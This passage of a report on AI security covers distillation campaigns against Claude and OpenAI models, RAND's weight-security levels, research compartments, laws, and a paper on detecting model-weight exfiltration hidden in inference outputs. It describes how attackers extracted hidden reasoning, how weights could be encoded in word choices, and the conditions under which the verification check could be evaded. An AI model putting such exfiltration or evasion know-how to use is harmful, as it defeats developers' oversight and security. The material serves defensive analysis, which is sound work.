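| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

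The periods differ, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of the companies. Anthropic also raised its figure for Alibaba as it investigated. In an earlier letter to American lawmakers, it had counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare.

This kind of copying can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. The companies in the February report used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and kept answers for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and its customers thought the answers came from Kimi.

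Anthropic says SenseTime bought recorded conversations from companies that resell access to Claude. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers such purchases harder to stop than direct attacks. The conversations may have come from real users with real questions, whose requests would have given Anthropic little reason for suspicion.

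OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that on 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send up to 16,000 requests, only about four per user, to try to reveal reasoning that its models normally hide. OpenAI linked a core group of the users to Moonshot but could not tell whether they had all been working together. It also said that nobody had hacked its systems.

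The campaign began on 1 July and peaked more than a week after Kimi K3's release on 16 July. Business Today suggests that Moonshot may have used the results to develop K3, but most of the campaign probably came too late for that.

### What the accused companies say

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*). The White House's science office had accused it in July of using data from Claude to improve K3 (Infobae, *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques*, 2026). Researchers responded that there was no evidence for the accusation, and some credited K3's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026).

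Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* in June. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused by name that September. He is right about the industry, but that does not answer the charge that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts.

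Anthropic has an interest in making these accusations, because it competes with the companies it names and wants the American government to limit their access to advanced chips. It describes some of its evidence, such as account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't check the records.

Still, OpenAI and Google describe similar campaigns, and American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory on 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The agencies may have relied partly on information from the developers. At least some of these companies probably did distill models on a large scale, although the exact counts could be wrong.

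How much distillation helped these companies is much less certain. EconoTimes notes that the published figures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI industry. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in which distilled models usually performed much worse than the models they learned from. Both findings could be right, since a weak model can improve a lot and still perform much worse than the model it learned from.

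If distillation did help a great deal, it also complicates the evidence about how models lose value over time, because Kimi K3 would be close to the leading models partly because Moonshot had copied them. A developer that stopped the copying might keep its lead for longer.

A distilled model is a less exact copy than stolen weights, but the copying can continue as the original improves. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A thief who wanted the new model's weights would have had to break in again. Distillation can also remove safeguards without anyone trying to remove them. Anthropic says the safeguards it builds into Claude do not carry over to a model trained on Claude's answers.

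In October Anthropic claimed that new defences had cut the extraction of Claude's reasoning by 90% to 99%, CNN Chile reported. It admitted that these defences sometimes block legitimate requests, and said it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around them. Some of the copying may have moved elsewhere. According to IBTimes UK, anonymous sources told The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because its defences were looser. None of the three companies had confirmed this.

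### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Distillation shows a competitor what a model can do but reveals much less about how the developer trained it. The algorithmic insights used in training get out the same way documents and conversations do. Ding copied Google's files into his own notes, and the hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 read about its technology in employees' messages. These secrets are so short that the transfer times above are irrelevant. A watermark doesn't help much either, because anyone who understands an idea can explain it in different words.

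Insights are harder to use than weights, because a competitor needs engineers who understand them and the chips and data to train a model. But insights can improve every model the competitor trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights are a single model that becomes outdated. Insights lose their value as secrets when someone else publishes the same idea or works it out independently. Their theft is also hard to prove, because a rival that starts using the same method can say its own researchers thought of it.

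## Which protections the record supports

No single measure would have stopped most of the 22 leaks compared above. A stronger login might have kept Kurtaj out of Rockstar, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from publishing Claude Code's source code by mistake. Fairly ordinary measures, such as deleting old copies and checking a package before release, would have helped most often. More advanced protections for model weights are under development, but they target attackers who barely appear in these cases.

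### Levels of protection for weights and ideas

How much security a company's model weights need depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to obtain weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then sorted attackers into five classes and described a security level to stop each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their rough resources | Some of the measures |
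|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, a few weeks, $10,000 | Physical login keys, no weights on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Software that makes copying weights difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their usual operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
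| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Weights on an isolated network, except those in use by customers |

SL3 is the first level meant to stop a dishonest employee, who has far less money than a criminal group but already has access. Staff can work with the weights only through restricted software, and the most sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company also plants decoys to catch intruders and has two independent layers of security, so one failure does not expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

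A company can't make up for weak security in one area by spending more on another. Even if it guards its main servers perfectly, a thief can steal a copy of the model's weights stored somewhere less secure.

The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but not on the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts had hardly any known thefts of weights to test these opinions against.

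In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights. They added six attack methods to the original 38, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and coaxing secrets out of a researcher in conversation. Their five levels of protection for insights add to the protections for weights, and a company can choose a different level for each. For example, a company that thinks thieves are more likely to want its weights might aim for level 4 for weights and only level 2 for insights.

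At level 3 for insights, a company divides its research into codenamed compartments, each with its own list of authorised people and confidentiality agreement. Staff can't use their own devices or plug in external storage. Software also restricts clipboard copying and screenshots, which might have hindered Ding at Google.

### Fewer copies and fewer readers

Deleting old copies would have limited several leaks, including those of Mainsoft's Windows code and the Steam2 archive. But a company may later need the files it deletes. Square Enix could reissue its *Mana* games only because Nintendo had kept the code. Moving old files to storage with no network connection can reduce the risk of a leak without deleting them.

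Letting fewer people read the remaining copies might have stopped the junior Apple employee who took iBoot. It would also have reduced what the hacker could read in OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. But it would not have prevented the Miqu leak, because Mistral had already limited the model to a few customers.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be able to read a model's weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking, cutting the group from 1,000 people to 30 would reduce the chance of a leak from 63% to 3%, by the formula used above for LLaMA's recipients.

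Restricted software makes the choice less stark, but a developer would have to build extra tools for researchers who need to examine or retrain the model itself.

### Do compartments slow research too much?

The case for compartments is that people can't leak ideas they never learned, and that an intruder or AI agent using one person's login sees only one part of the research.

The case against compartments is that useful ideas often come from combining different projects. A researcher who can't read about another team's failed experiment may spend months repeating it. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, a rule that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider particularly difficult in AI research. That level can also involve travel restrictions and on-site housing, which would probably drive some researchers to a competitor.

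The experts in their study mostly accepted that security is needed and that it has drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks in a particular company. Suppose compartments slow research by 10%, so that a developer loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. A competitor that steals a year's insights might gain 12 months. On those numbers, compartments would be worthwhile if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by at least ten percentage points.

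This is only a rough comparison. The slowdown helps every competitor, whereas a theft may help only one. A competitor might also lack the chips to use what it stole, or might have discovered some of the ideas already. But a government might want to prevent the theft regardless of what happens to the developer's lead, because the insights could help someone build a dangerous model.

Better figures for the slowdown would help settle the dispute, and at least one developer has tried to measure it. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one or two years. Anthropic reported that by October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and that it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It did not say how large the slowdown was.

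In the meantime, a sensible compromise is to keep most research open within the company and restrict the few ideas that would help a competitor most. Level 2 for insights already requires something like this, with teams sharing sensitive research only with people who need it. But a company may not know which ideas matter most until they work, and by then many people will have read about them.

### Logins, contractors and releases

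A physical login key responds only to the real website, so a thief can't log in with a password typed into a fake page. Such keys would probably have stopped the Xbox Underground from entering Microsoft's developer portal with other people's passwords. They might also have protected Rockstar in 2022, if the reports of phishing are right.

Physical security keys would not have helped Electronic Arts, whose intruders bought a stolen login cookie. Such a cookie shows that someone has already logged in, so the website does not require the key again. A company that uses physical keys also needs a procedure for helping staff who lose one, and it has to be strict enough to stop someone with a story like the one those intruders told the support desk. The keys are cheap, so their main drawback is inconvenience.

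The simplest limit on contractors is to give them only the parts they need, which reduced the damage when Mainsoft's Windows code leaked. Anthropic could have limited the Mythos incident by checking each user's permission to use that model. RAND's SL3 goes further and requires suppliers' security to match the developer's own. That could rule out small suppliers, and it would not help when a partner needs the whole asset, as a console maker does when it approves a finished game.

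Checks before release perhaps offer the best value of any measure here. Four of the 22 leaks were probably accidental publications. The remedies already mentioned cost little and delay releases only slightly. They include blocking packages that contain a source map, keeping files private by default and having a second person check important documents.

### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data gives the owner time to notice a theft. It might have helped Insomniac, but not Google, because Ding's documents were small. It also suits model weights better than games, because a studio routinely sends large builds to testers, while a language model's answers are mostly short text.

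At SL4, hardware enforces the cap, so an intruder who controls the software can't simply raise it. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate users, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and seriously harm the service. Both groups may be right about different services, because a cap that is generous for text could be far too low for video.

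A cap also has to let answers through to customers, and an intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in them. For example, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this.

The method works because a model's answers are less random than they look. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it calculates how likely every option is, then uses a random number to pick one. The computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so someone with the same model, question and seed should get almost the same answer. In the experiments, tiny rounding differences could change only about 2% of tokens.

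The developer records every question, answer and seed. A separate server then picks some answers at random and checks whether a trusted copy of the model would have chosen the same tokens. Checking an answer is several times faster than generating it, because the server can process the whole answer at once.

A thief can still hide data wherever the checker would accept more than one token. If it would accept k tokens, his choice among them can convey at most log₂ k bits, or one bit when k is two. If the checker would accept two tokens at 2% of positions and only one elsewhere, he could send an average of 0.02 bits per token. With a free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, he could send 17 bits per token, or 850 times as much.

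That calculation is idealised. Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, they calculated that the method would leave a thief with less than 0.5% of the original capacity. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

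It is less clear how many false alarms the method would produce. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 1%, while the main text gives 0.01%. For a service that produced a billion tokens a day, the first rate would mean up to 10 million false alarms a day and the second 100,000. Either is too many for people to review individually, so the developer would have to look for users or machines with unusually many suspicious tokens. The paper leaves open how best to do that.

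The method also assumes that the intruder does not control the checking server, alter the records or predict which answers the server will check, and that he has no other way to send data out. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common technique for speeding up models, and they concede that a clever attacker might find prompts that leave more tokens open. Their experiments cover only text, so a thief might turn to pictures or voice if the service offers them.

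The method could not have prevented any of the three leaks of weights described earlier. Meta and Mistral had handed over copies, and whoever took NovelAI's model probably copied the files directly. The method is useful because it closes a route that thieves might try once a developer has blocked the easier ones.

Anthropic, where one of the paper's authors works, has built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic said the prototype was meant to detect tampering with a model, but did not say whether it uses the paper's method. While building it, Anthropic also began digitally signing all of its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare and harmless fault.

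### Encryption, watermarks and prosecution

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, a protection built into some chips, would be a major improvement, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. The record can't confirm their view, because none of the 22 leaks is known to have involved reading weights from a chip's memory. Developers should fix their logins first, but they should probably also prepare for attacks on chip memory, since a state that has failed to steal a login might try one.

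Watermarks cost little, but they help only once a copy becomes public. At level 4 for insights, a company can use a related method, the canary trap, in which it gives different people slightly different false information and sees which version leaks. This also works for ideas too short to watermark, but it could mislead honest colleagues who rely on the false details.

Prosecution has a mixed record. It eventually stopped Pokora and Kurtaj, but Kurtaj and Clark both offended again while on bail, and police can't easily arrest spies who work from abroad. The threat of prison may better deter employees with careers to lose, though it did not stop Ding.

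### What security experts want next

A company can take most of these measures on its own. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the whole field should do. They ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Confidential computing came fourth, and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights came eighth.

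The ranking by cost-effectiveness was quite different. A public collection of security tools and guidance came first, standards for red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses) came second, and plans for responding to incidents came third. Confidential computing was not among the top six, presumably because it is expensive or difficult to introduce.

Incident sharing did well in both rankings, coming sixth for cost-effectiveness. OpenAI's silence about its 2023 break-in is a good argument for it. Companies may hesitate to report such incidents if they expect bad publicity or lawsuits, so it makes sense to let them share details confidentially.

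Three of the paper's authors stand to gain from its advice because they work for Irregular, a firm that sells red-teaming to AI developers. Two of them are founders who own part of the firm. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Standards for red-teaming are still a reasonable idea, but their second place would be weak evidence even without the conflict of interest, because the group that ranked them was so small.

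### What developers have promised

Anthropic's current roadmap sets two main deadlines for its own security. By January 2027 it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for signs of intruders and of worrying behaviour by staff or models. By July 2027 it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements that would protect its weights and training. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of its data centres. Anthropic has redacted parts of the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable but makes its progress harder to check.

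These are goals, and Anthropic can change them. Its original policy, from 2023, was firmer. Anthropic describes it as a set of if-then commitments, under which a model that reached a certain level of ability would require stricter safeguards, including against the theft of its weights. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the 2026 version left "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about decisions to release models. A flexible roadmap lets a company drop a plan that proves useless or postpone one that proves inconvenient, and outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened.

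The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also called for stronger security as models became more dangerous. Google DeepMind stated its recommendations using RAND's levels. In August 2026, OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. That is perhaps a better sign of its priorities than a written promise, since it had to take those engineers from other projects.

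### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and the hardware they run on. "Adequate" leaves a lot of room for argument, but a regulator can at least ask a developer to justify its choices.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights. It does not set a particular level of security. Anthropic has a separate document to meet the law's requirement, alongside its voluntary policy.

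SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a broader definition that would include any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights. This would be much more useful, because the authorities would hear about a theft before anyone used the model to cause harm. Neither definition would clearly cover the theft of algorithmic insights, so an incident like OpenAI's in 2023 could still go unreported.

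### Secrecy and staff who report dangers

Strict secrecy can also hide things the public ought to know and make a company look safer than it is. Outsiders learned about OpenAI's 2023 break-in, and about years of staff warnings over its security, because people talked to reporters.

Companies have reasonable arguments for restricting what employees disclose. An employee who describes a security flaw in public may show attackers how to use it. Employees can also be wrong, especially if they see only one part of the company's work. A company that lets staff decide which secrets to reveal also can't promise its partners that it will keep theirs.

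But compartments make internal mistakes harder to catch, because fewer people know enough to notice them. Managers may also ignore a warning that would delay a release. People who want to report a danger usually don't need to publish anything valuable. For example, an employee can say that a model gives dangerous help with weapons without sharing its weights or explaining how the company trained it.

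Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection as a security measure at level 2, which makes sense because an employee who trusts the official channels has less reason to send documents to a journalist. At level 4, though, they also have companies review what staff publish and post on social media. A company could easily use these reviews to suppress embarrassing criticism as well as to protect secrets, unless someone outside management can hear complaints.

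SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a danger by chance might have to rely on more general laws.

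Federal law also protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report a suspected violation of the law. That may not help someone worried about a model that is dangerous but legal.

Neither law gives the same protection to an employee who goes straight to the press. But the EU's whistleblowing rules, which apply to breaches of the AI Act, can protect a person who goes public if the authorities fail to act on a report, or if there is good reason to believe the public faces imminent danger.
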